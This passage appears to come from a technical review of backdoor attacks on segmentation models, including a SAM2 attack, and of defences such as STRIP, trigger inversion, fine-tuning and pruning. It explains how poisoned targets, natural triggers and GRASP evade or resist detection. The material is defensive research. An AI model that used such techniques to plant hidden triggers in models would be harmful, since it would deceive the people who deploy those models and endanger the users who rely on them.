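where f_a(i) is the response of map a at position i. Suppose two maps respond with (1, 2, 1) and (2, 1, 0) at three positions. Then G_ab is 2 + 2 + 0 = 4. If a trigger at the third position raises both responses to 5, the sum becomes 2 + 2 + 25 = 29. Beatrix compares these sums with those of clean images of the same class.

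A street scene has no single class, so Zhang and colleagues first grouped the images by the class that covers the most pixels, such as road. They then tried a selected class, which they give as car. Each test used 100 poisoned and 100 clean images. As before, the false alarms are calculated from the other scores:

| Change | Largest class: poisoned / clean flagged | Selected class: poisoned / clean flagged |
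|---|---|---|
| Car to person | 8% / 3% | 0% / 0% |
| Car to road | 1% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Road to car | 4% / 1% | 11% / 8% |
| Sidewalk to road | 6% / 4% | 55% / 24% |

Beatrix had the highest recall on the sidewalk attack, but it also flagged 24 per cent of the clean images in that test and none in the car-to-person and car-to-road tests. Some of the difference in recall therefore comes from a looser effective threshold. The researchers attribute the higher recall to the large area that the sidewalk attack changes, but that doesn't explain why Beatrix caught only 6 per cent of the poisoned images from the same attack when it scored the largest class.

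The two attacks with a recall of zero are the two that turn every car into something else. If Beatrix finds the car pixels from the model's output or the altered labels, these attacks leave it no pixels to score, which may explain the zeros. Scoring the road might detect erasure better, because the features of the hidden cars would end up there.

The results for fine-grained attacks are harder to trust. For the attack on one car, the preprint reports that Beatrix was 51.8 per cent accurate with the largest class. With 200 images, each image changes the accuracy by half a percentage point, so that figure is possible only if the test used a different number of images or averaged several runs.

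Spectral Signatures also uses the network's features but searches for outliers among the training images. It subtracts the average features of a group, finds the direction v in which the group varies most, and scores each image as

score = [(f − f̄)·v]²,

where f is the image's features and f̄ the average. Suppose five images have the features (4, 2), (6, 2), (5, 1), (5, 3) and (5, 12). Their average is (5, 4), and they vary most in the second number. The scores are 4, 4, 9, 1 and 64, so the last image would be the first to go.

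This method should work well against BadVSFM, the attack on SAM2, because the attack's first stage gives every triggered frame nearly the same features as a single target image. Those frames should form a tight cluster away from the rest. But the defender needs the training videos to find that cluster, and in the BadVSFM scenario the attacker publishes only the model's weights.

### Does an empty mask evade STRIP?

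Zhang and colleagues tested STRIP and Spectral Signatures on BadVSFM with a solid patch as the trigger and an empty mask as the target. The table gives the ASR, followed by the mIoU on clean frames:

| Defence | Point prompt | Box prompt | Mask prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.0% / 0.556 | 92.2% / 0.852 | 48.3% / 0.895 |
| Spectral Signatures | 97.9% / 0.820 | 88.8% / 0.866 | 53.2% / 0.890 |
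| STRIP | 97.9% / 0.834 | 92.2% / 0.876 | 53.0% / 0.891 |

They conclude that neither method can reliably detect the attack, because an empty target leaves the predictions almost unchanged. For STRIP, this argument seems backwards, because the method, as they describe it, is supposed to flag outputs that stay the same under perturbation.

The claim makes more sense if clean frames look equally stable. Most of a clean frame is background, which SAM2 will usually leave out of the mask whatever picture is blended in. Suppose background pixels have an entropy of 0.01 and object pixels 0.50. In a frame of 854 by 480 pixels, an object of 20,000 pixels gives an average entropy of 0.034, clearly above the 0.010 of a triggered frame with a stable empty mask. An object of 1,000 pixels gives only 0.011, which would be hard to distinguish from the triggered frame using STRIP.

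That would be a fault in the averaging, and comparing the masks with each other could avoid it. The masks from different blends should overlap only partly for a clean frame, but for a triggered frame they should all be empty and therefore identical, however small the object is. The detector would still need to allow for objects that have gone out of sight, but it could avoid most of these cases by checking the frame on which the user clicks, because people rarely click on an object they can't see.

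Detection rates can't be worked out from the published numbers, which give ASR after a defence. Suppose STRIP flags 900 of 1,000 triggered frames, and the model returns an empty mask on 98 of the other 100. The ASR among the remaining frames is 98 per cent, even though STRIP caught most of the triggered frames.

The increase in clean scores also suggests that the researchers did more than detect poisoned images. With point prompts, the mIoU rose from 0.556 to 0.834, but STRIP doesn't change the model, so it can't raise the score on the same frames. The preprint doesn't explain the increase. The researchers may have retrained the model after removing flagged samples or scored only the frames that passed.

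STRIP should detect a forced circle even more easily than an empty mask. The circle has the same shape and position in every triggered frame, so it would stay the same when STRIP blends the frame with different images. Zhang and colleagues report defence results only for the empty mask. A useful test would run STRIP on both targets and report how many triggered and clean frames it flags for each type of prompt.

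### Losses that fall too fast

Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) works during training. As the all-to-X attacks on classifiers showed, its weakness is a target that depends on what is in the picture. In the BadSeg tests, ABL used each image's training loss to separate suspicious images from the rest and then retrained the network on what remained. Zhang and colleagues report the following results for ConvNeXt-T, with clean mIoU out of 100:

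| Change | ASR before | ASR after | Clean mIoU before | Clean mIoU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car to person | 93.5% | 78.0% | 62.7 | 55.2 |
| Car to road | 94.3% | 77.5% | 63.1 | 58.8 |
| Road to car | 98.4% | 89.6% | 62.6 | 52.1 |
| Sidewalk to road | 93.2% | 90.9% | 62.8 | 55.1 |

ABL weakened the attacks on cars by 15 to 17 points but barely affected the one on sidewalks. It also reduced clean accuracy by 4 to 11 points. According to the preprint, ABL can mitigate simpler attacks such as the black line of Li and colleagues, but that attack scored only 18.2 per cent before the defence and 15.9 per cent after it.

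Dilution also affects the training loss. Suppose a normal pixel has a loss of 0.30 and a relabelled car covers 3 per cent of the image. Once the network has learned the trigger, the loss on the car's pixels might be 0.05, which lowers the image's average from 0.300 to only 0.2925. A threshold that detects such a small difference will also discard many clean images, which may be one reason for the lost accuracy.

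Earlier in training, a poisoned image can have a high loss instead of a low one. Before the network has learned the trigger, it still recognises the car and might give "road" a probability of only 0.02. The loss for each of the car's pixels is then −ln 0.02 = 3.9, which raises the image's average loss to 0.41. This makes the image one of the hardest to learn, so a defence that removes the easiest images would keep it.

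An attack that labels every pixel as wall should be much easier for ABL to find. One simple rule covers the entire image, so the loss should fall quickly everywhere. The BadSeg tests didn't include this kind of target.

### Natural triggers

Abbasi and colleagues tested ConSeg and its pasted triggers against STRIP, TeCo and a frequency detector. When set to reject 0.5, 1 or 2 per cent of clean images, STRIP missed between 98.3 and 100 per cent of the poisoned ones. A detector that flagged 2 per cent of images at random would miss about 98 per cent of the poisoned ones. TeCo's AUC and F1 score, which combines precision and recall, were both close to 50 per cent on all three datasets.

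The frequency detector breaks an image down into coarse and fine patterns with a discrete cosine transform. An artificial trigger tends to add unusual fine detail, and a separate classifier learns to recognise it. The average results were:

| Attack | Trigger | Accuracy | F1 score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influencer attack | Hello Kitty picture | 87% | 78% | 97% |
| Simple relabelling | object in the scene | 48% | 0.7% | 47% |
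| ConSeg | pasted object | 49% | 0% | 55% |

The frequency detector doesn't use the labels or the model's output, so the choice of target can't affect it directly. Simple relabelling evaded it just as well as ConSeg did, so the evasion is probably due to the natural triggers, as in the chatbot test.

The preprints report conflicting results on whether STRIP can detect the Influencer attack. In the ConSeg preprint, Abbasi and colleagues show entropy scores that clearly separate poisoned images from clean ones. In the BadSeg tests, STRIP flagged 4 per cent of the poisoned images and about 12 per cent of the clean ones. The experiments used different networks and implementations of the attack, and Abbasi and colleagues don't explain how they combined the entropy of many pixels into one score. If they used the most stable region rather than the average, for example, dilution would have been less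 of a problem.

### Scoring regions and classes separately

Scoring small regions would avoid dilution. In the earlier example, erasing the car would lower the entropy score by 0.45 instead of 0.0135. But the detector would need a normal value for that region to compare against. An entropy of 0.05 is ordinary for road, so it would be suspicious only if there were other evidence that the region should contain a car.

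More scores also mean more chances of a false alarm. If a detector tested each of 19 classes separately and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of clean images in each test, it would flag about 17 per cent of clean images overall, assuming the tests were independent. Each test could flag only about one clean image in 1,900 if the total were to stay at 1 per cent. A backdoor that changes a large region might still produce a strong enough signal to be detected, but a faint change in a distant car probably wouldn't.

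For training data, it might be better to look for regions where the label doesn't match the image. A defender could train a network on a small set of images with trusted labels and use it to check the rest. An erased car would appear as a connected patch that is labeled road but that the trusted network confidently classifies as car. This check requires no assumptions about the trigger, so a natural trigger would give the attacker no advantage. It would also find accidental annotation mistakes, which the defender would probably want to correct anyway. It would work less well for sidewalk and road, where even a good network makes mistakes.

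To check images given to a trained model, the defender could cover one small part of the image at a time and watch for changes in the predicted labels elsewhere. Liu and colleagues describe NEO, a detector for classifiers that similarly paints over random areas. In a segmentation model, covering a sticker on a lamp post might make a car several metres away reappear in the output. Covering a harmless patch should rarely do that. The detector would look for a change in one connected region, because averaging over the whole image could hide it.

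The BadSeg, ConSeg and BadVSFM preprints report no tests of either idea. The BadSeg benchmark also leaves out the defence that Mao and colleagues proposed alongside their OFBA attack in 2023. The paper's title suggests that this defence was meant for semantic segmentation. Covering small patches would fail against a trigger that fills the whole frame, such as the slight warp in the BadVSFM tests, because most of the trigger would remain visible.

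## Scanning and repairing a trained model

A defender who has only a model's weights, and may never see an image containing the trigger, can still search the model for a backdoor or retrain it on clean images to try to remove one. The search depends heavily on the target output because the defender needs some idea of what the backdoor does.

### Reconstructing the trigger

Neural Cleanse, which Wang, Yao and colleagues published in 2019, scans image classifiers by trying to reconstruct the trigger, an approach called trigger inversion. It needs the model and a small set of clean images. As Zhu, Tang and colleagues explain in *Gradient Shaping* (2024), the search looks for a patch that changes the model's answer to a suspected label c while covering as little of the image as possible. It uses the attacker's own blending formula, x′ = (1 − λ)x + λt, but treats both the opacity λ and the pattern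 t as unknown. Gradient descent then adjusts them to minimise

cost = Σ loss(f(x′), c) + w Σ λᵢ.

The first sum runs over the clean images and is small when the model assigns the label c to their patched versions. The second adds up the patch's opacity over all pixels, and w sets how heavily a large patch is penalized.

The scanner repeats this for every label and compares the sizes of the patches. Suppose a classifier has five labels, and the smallest patches that force them cover 310, 290, 320, 300 and 24 pixels. The median is 300 and the typical deviation from it is 10, so the last label, 276 pixels below the median, is a clear outlier. Forcing a label normally requires a patch large enough to overwhelm the rest of the picture, but a backdoor allows a much smaller patch to work.

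Inversion methods work well on ordinary backdoors. Zhu and colleagues counted eleven rounds of TrojAI, a competition in detecting backdoored models, and inversion methods won nine of them. But Neural Cleanse assumes that the trigger sends every image to the same label, so it failed against all-to-X attacks with two or more targets. In these attacks, the true trigger sends only some of the images to any one label, so its loss is no longer low.

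### From 19 searches to 342

A search for a patch that turns the whole scene into road can miss a backdoor that turns only the cars into road. The attacker's trigger will look like a failure, since it leaves the rest of the scene unchanged. To find it, the defender has to calculate the loss on the car pixels alone, and must repeat the search for every other pair of victim and target classes. With 19 classes, that means 19 × 18 = 342 searches instead of 19.

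The extra computing is manageable. If each search took five minutes (an invented figure), 342 searches would take 28.5 hours. False alarms are a bigger problem. If the outlier test wrongly flagged 1 per cent of pairs and the tests were independent, it would flag at least one pair in 97 per cent of clean models. To wrongly flag only 1 per cent of clean models, it could wrongly flag no more than about one pair in 34,000.

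Some class pairs are also easier to switch than others, even in a clean model. A small patch might make a clean network label the surrounding sidewalk as road, while making it label a bus as sky could take a very large patch. Comparing all 342 patch sizes with one another would therefore flag pairs that are naturally easy to switch. It would be better to compare each pair's patch size with the sizes for the same pair in several clean models.

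A defender could cut the number of searches back to 19, one per class, by looking for the smallest patch that makes the network stop recognising that class, whatever it predicts instead. One search for a patch that hides cars would cover all 18 possible targets. However, adversarial patches can also hide cars from a clean network, so the scanner would again need clean models for comparison.

Detecting a backdoor that adds a nonexistent object to the output requires a different search. If the attacker wants the model to label part of the road as a car, a search for a trigger that relabels the whole road as car would miss the backdoor. A suitable search would have to reward any car-sized region that the model newly labels as car.

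The trigger's position also complicates the search. A search that always puts the patch in the same corner could miss both a BadSeg trigger at the centre of a car and an Influencer trigger on a distant wall. The scanner should try its patch at many positions, and for BadSeg it should also scale the patch to the object.

These are only proposals, because the BadSeg, BadVSFM and Influencer experiments include no trigger inversion. In 2024, Cheng, Shen and colleagues published OdScan, a scanner for object detectors, which also have a fixed list of classes.

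### Too many masks to test

For SAM2, a defender would in principle have to test masks instead of classes. An 854 by 480 frame has 409,920 pixels and therefore 2^409,920 possible binary masks, far too many for any scanner to try.

Most of these masks would be useless to an attacker, so a short list could cover the likely ones. It might contain the empty mask, the full mask, and discs of three sizes at each of nine positions, which makes 29 searches. The discs don't have to match the attacker's shape exactly, because a search for a slightly misplaced circle could still reveal that the model was outputting a shape unrelated to the object.

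The defender could also avoid the list by searching for a patch that makes the model produce matching masks for unrelated frames. A clean model's masks for a dog on the left and a cyclist on the right barely overlap. A backdoor with a fixed target makes the two masks identical when the trigger is present, whether the target is an empty mask, a circle or a logo. This search would miss a target that depends on the object, such as the correct mask with a wider border.

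For BadVSFM, the search could examine the image encoder's outputs instead of the masks. If a small patch made the encoder produce similar outputs for a street and a beach, that would be strong evidence of tampering. The solid patch in the BadVSFM tests was 40 pixels square, or 0.4 per cent of the frame.

Meta's original SAM2 weights are public, so a defender can compare a suspect model with the original, which buyers of other models often can't do. Altered images can stop even a clean SAM2 from segmenting objects, but if the suspect model needs a much smaller patch than the original does, a backdoor is a likely explanation. An image warp like the one in the WaNet tests moves pixels instead of covering them, so a scanner looking for a patch could miss it. Zhang and colleagues suggest inversion methods designed for video as future work.

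### Backdoors that are harder to reconstruct

Trigger inversion relies on the backdoor responding to approximate copies of the trigger. Zhu and colleagues measure this tolerance with the trigger effective radius, the smallest change to the trigger that stops it from working, averaged over many images. They compared ten attacks on CIFAR-10 and found that Neural Cleanse generally detected those with a larger radius more easily. The radius accounted for 60 per cent of the variation in detection scores.

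As a simplified example, suppose a search starts at a random point on a line 100 units long and succeeds only if it starts in the right valley. Twenty attempts have a 99 per cent chance of finding a valley 20 units wide, but only an 18 per cent chance of finding one that is 1 unit wide. The search must also take small steps in a narrow valley, or it will jump across.

Zhu and colleagues showed that an attacker who can only contribute training data can use their method, GRASP, to make the radius smaller. The table gives the AUC for four scanners on CIFAR-10 classifiers with a simple patch trigger. An AUC of 50 per cent is no better than guessing.

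| Scanner | Ordinary backdoor | With GRASP |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 79.9% | 54.7% |
| TABOR | 84.0% | 56.1% |
| K-arm | 85.3% | 60.1% |
| Pixel | 91.8% | 80.2% |

According to the paper's introduction, GRASP defeats all four, but Pixel still detected it fairly well. It is also unclear how many models these figures are based on. The paper describes two clean and two backdoored models for each combination of dataset and network, which is too few to produce an AUC of 79.9 per cent in a single comparison.

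GRASP also interferes with repair. A defender who has reconstructed a trigger can add it to clean images, keep the correct labels, and retrain the model to ignore it. Retraining with TABOR's reconstruction reduced the attack success rate (ASR) of the ordinary backdoor by 97.5 percentage points, but that of the GRASP version by only 1.5, because the reconstructed pattern was largely unrelated to the attacker's trigger.

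The GRASP results give defenders little reason to assume that changes in distance and lighting would stop a printed trigger from using this technique. Under the strongest change in brightness, the ASR was 69 per cent with GRASP and 75 per cent without it. Under the strongest change in contrast, it was 14 per cent with GRASP and 7 per cent without it. The radius measures the most damaging small change to the trigger, which ordinary changes in lighting may rarely resemble.

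All of these experiments used classifiers. GRASP changes only how precisely the trigger must match, not the model's response, so it could plausibly work with any segmentation target. A defender might then turn to weight analysis, which looks for signs of tampering in the model's weights and often learns them from sample models. This doesn't require a list of targets, but the AUC was only 57 to 73 per cent against attacks that Zhu and colleagues chose for their resistance to weight analysis. The BadSeg project trained about 500 models, and a collection of that size would allow a first test of the method on segmentation.

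### Fine-tuning on clean images

The simplest repair is to continue training on images that the defender trusts. In both the BadSeg and the Influencer tests, the researchers fine-tuned for ten epochs (passes through the data) on clean sets equal to 1, 5 or 10 per cent of the training data. For Cityscapes, 10 per cent is about 300 images. The table gives the remaining ASR in per cent:

| Attack | Before | 1% clean data | 5% | 10% |
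|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadSeg, car to person | 93.5 | 92.9 | 60.7 | 49.0 |
| BadSeg, car to road | 94.3 | 90.5 | 62.0 | 52.9 |
| BadSeg, road to car | 98.4 | 97.6 | 72.3 | 58.1 |
| BadSeg, sidewalk to road | 93.2 | 91.9 | 68.5 | 56.3 |
| Influencer, trigger in a random place | 93.0 | 91.1 | 41.7 | 7.7 |
| Influencer, trigger next to a car | 95.5 | 95.2 | 59.1 | 55.1 |
| Influencer, random place and scrambled labels | 96.8 | 95.5 | 47.1 | 29.5 |

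Using 1 per cent of the data had almost no effect. With 10 per cent, the four BadSeg directions ended within about 9 points of one another, while the three Influencer attacks ended as much as 47 points apart, even though all three turn cars into road. The way Lan and colleagues prepared the poisoned images therefore mattered far more than the choice of target did in BadSeg.

The invented-car attack kept the highest ASR, but it also started with the highest. The sidewalk attack kept the largest share of its original ASR (60 per cent) and the car-to-person attack kept the smallest (52 per cent). These are single runs, so the order could easily change.

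Zhang and colleagues suggest that the backdoor persists because a segmentation network mixes trigger features with the features it uses for ordinary images. That could explain why part of the attack survives, but not why the basic Influencer attack nearly disappeared. In Zhang and colleagues' own tests with 10 per cent clean data, the ASR fell to 39 per cent for the Influencer attack and 31 per cent for OFBA. Neither they nor Lan and colleagues compare fine-tuning with the defence that Mao and colleagues proposed for OFBA.

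An ASR of about 50 per cent after fine-tuning could mean a useful repair for one target and a failed repair for another. If fine-tuning restores half of each erased car, the planning software may detect an obstacle and brake. If it removes half of each invented car, the remaining half may still make the vehicle brake, which is what the attacker wanted. An erasure attack also remains dangerous if fine-tuning restores half of the cars completely and leaves the others invisible, but the ASR can't distinguish this from restoring half of each car because it only counts pixels.

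The BadSeg preprint doesn't report clean accuracy after fine-tuning, so any loss of accuracy from the repair is unknown. It also doesn't show how the ASR changes with more than 10 per cent clean data. The ASR was still falling at that point for every attack in the table, so a defender with a larger trusted dataset could probably reduce it further.

### Why the empty mask survived

Fine-tuning had almost no effect on BadVSFM. Zhang and colleagues also used ten epochs and the same shares of clean data, with an empty mask as the target. Each cell gives the ASR, followed by the mean IoU (mIoU) on clean frames:

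| Prompt | Before | 1% clean data | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 93.0% / 0.556 | 97.4% / 0.655 | 97.9% / 0.778 | 97.8% / 0.784 |
| Box | 92.2% / 0.852 | 90.8% / 0.860 | 98.3% / 0.810 | 98.4% / 0.804 |
| Mask | 48.3% / 0.895 | 49.3% / 0.891 | 44.4% / 0.886 | 44.1% / 0.885 |

With 10 per cent clean data, the attack success rate rose for point and box prompts. It fell by 4.2 percentage points for mask prompts, although the preprint describes this as an increase.

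The fine-tuning was strong enough to change the model, because clean mIoU with point prompts rose by 0.23. The metric also can't explain the difference from BadSeg, because the strict count of empty masks should be the first to fall if fine-tuning restores even part of the object.

The attacker's control over training is a more likely cause. BadVSFM trains the encoder to map triggered frames to a separate region of feature space, and later training on clean frames may do little to undo that. A network that learns from poisoned data is not explicitly trained to separate triggered frames in this way. Its response to the trigger may depend more on features it also uses for clean images, and fine-tuning changes those features.

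The preprint doesn't specify which loss produced the opposing gradients of clean and triggered frames, so the gradients don't settle whether training on clean frames would weaken the backdoor. If the researchers measured the triggered frames' loss against the attacker's mask, training on clean frames should weaken the backdoor. If they measured it against the correct mask, that training should strengthen the backdoor, as seems to have happened with points and boxes.

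The choice of target may also matter, because stage 1 of the attack alone produced most of the empty masks with point and box prompts. If an empty mask is SAM2's normal response to features that don't match the prompt, there is no reason for fine-tuning on clean frames to remove that response, and it may even make it more reliable.

A circle should be easier to remove, because the decoder has to learn an unusual shape that it never has to produce in clean training. But removing the circle might not restore the object's mask. If the encoder still displaces the features, the model could return an empty mask, and the attack success rate for the circle would drop to zero while the object remained missing. Recovery could be confirmed only by measuring the overlap with the correct mask on triggered frames.

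The BadSeg attack that erases SAM2's masks through poisoned data could be used to separate these causes. Researchers could take a model backdoored this way and a BadVSFM model with the same architecture and target, fine-tune both on the same clean images, and count the empty masks from each. If only the BadSeg model recovered, the attacker's control over training would be the main reason BadVSFM survives.

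### Pruning

Pruning is based on the idea that a backdoor uses parts of the network that are inactive on clean images. The defender runs clean images through the model, finds the least active channels in a late layer, and sets them to zero.

Pruning had little effect in all three sets of experiments. In the BadSeg tests, removing 10 per cent of the channels in the final layer changed the ASR by less than 2 points in all four directions. Lan and colleagues removed 30 of the 256 channels in the last convolutional layer, which reduced the ASR of the basic Influencer attack from 93 to 84 per cent and the ASRs of the other two attacks by 2 and 4 points. Removing 30 channels from the BadVSFM model raised the ASR from 93.0 to 98.2 per cent with point prompts and lowered it from 48.3 to 42.4 per cent with mask prompts.

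Zhang and colleagues attribute pruning's failure to trigger features being spread across many channels and positions. The choice of target could be another reason. When the backdoor turns a car into road, the last layer can use the same channels that recognise real road. Those channels are active in almost every street scene, so pruning doesn't remove them. A rare target might rely on channels that are usually inactive, which pruning would remove. Pruning the BadSeg model that turns cars into trains would be a simple way to test this.

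Pruning has even less to remove when the target is an empty mask, because the model only has to leave the object out. Zeroing channels could even help the attacker by removing the remaining evidence of an object. This fits the higher ASR with point prompts but doesn't explain the lower ASR with mask prompts.

Repair can fail on classifiers too. Zhu and colleagues tested fine-pruning, which combines pruning with fine-tuning, against DEFEAT, an attack with a nearly invisible trigger. When they limited the loss of accuracy on clean images to 5 per cent, the attack still succeeded 81 per cent of the time on CIFAR-10.

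### Replacing the image encoder

BadVSFM changes only SAM2's image encoder and mask decoder, so a defender could try a more drastic repair by replacing the suspect encoder with Meta's original and fine-tuning the model on trusted images. In the BadVSFM tests, the malicious decoder almost never produced an empty mask without the altered encoder, so replacing the encoder should remove most of the danger.

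The drawback is that the defender may have downloaded the model for its encoder. Much of the value of a medical version of SAM2, for example, may come from the encoder's training on medical images. To recover some of that value, the defender could train Meta's encoder to reproduce the suspect encoder's features on clean scans. The copy would learn how the specialised encoder represents tissue and lesions, but its training would include no examples of how that encoder responds to the trigger.

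This would fail if the trigger were an ordinary feature of the scans, such as a common label or instrument, because the copy would learn the malicious response too. The defender also needs enough scans to train the copy. With very few, it might be safer to start from Meta's weights and accept a less accurate model.
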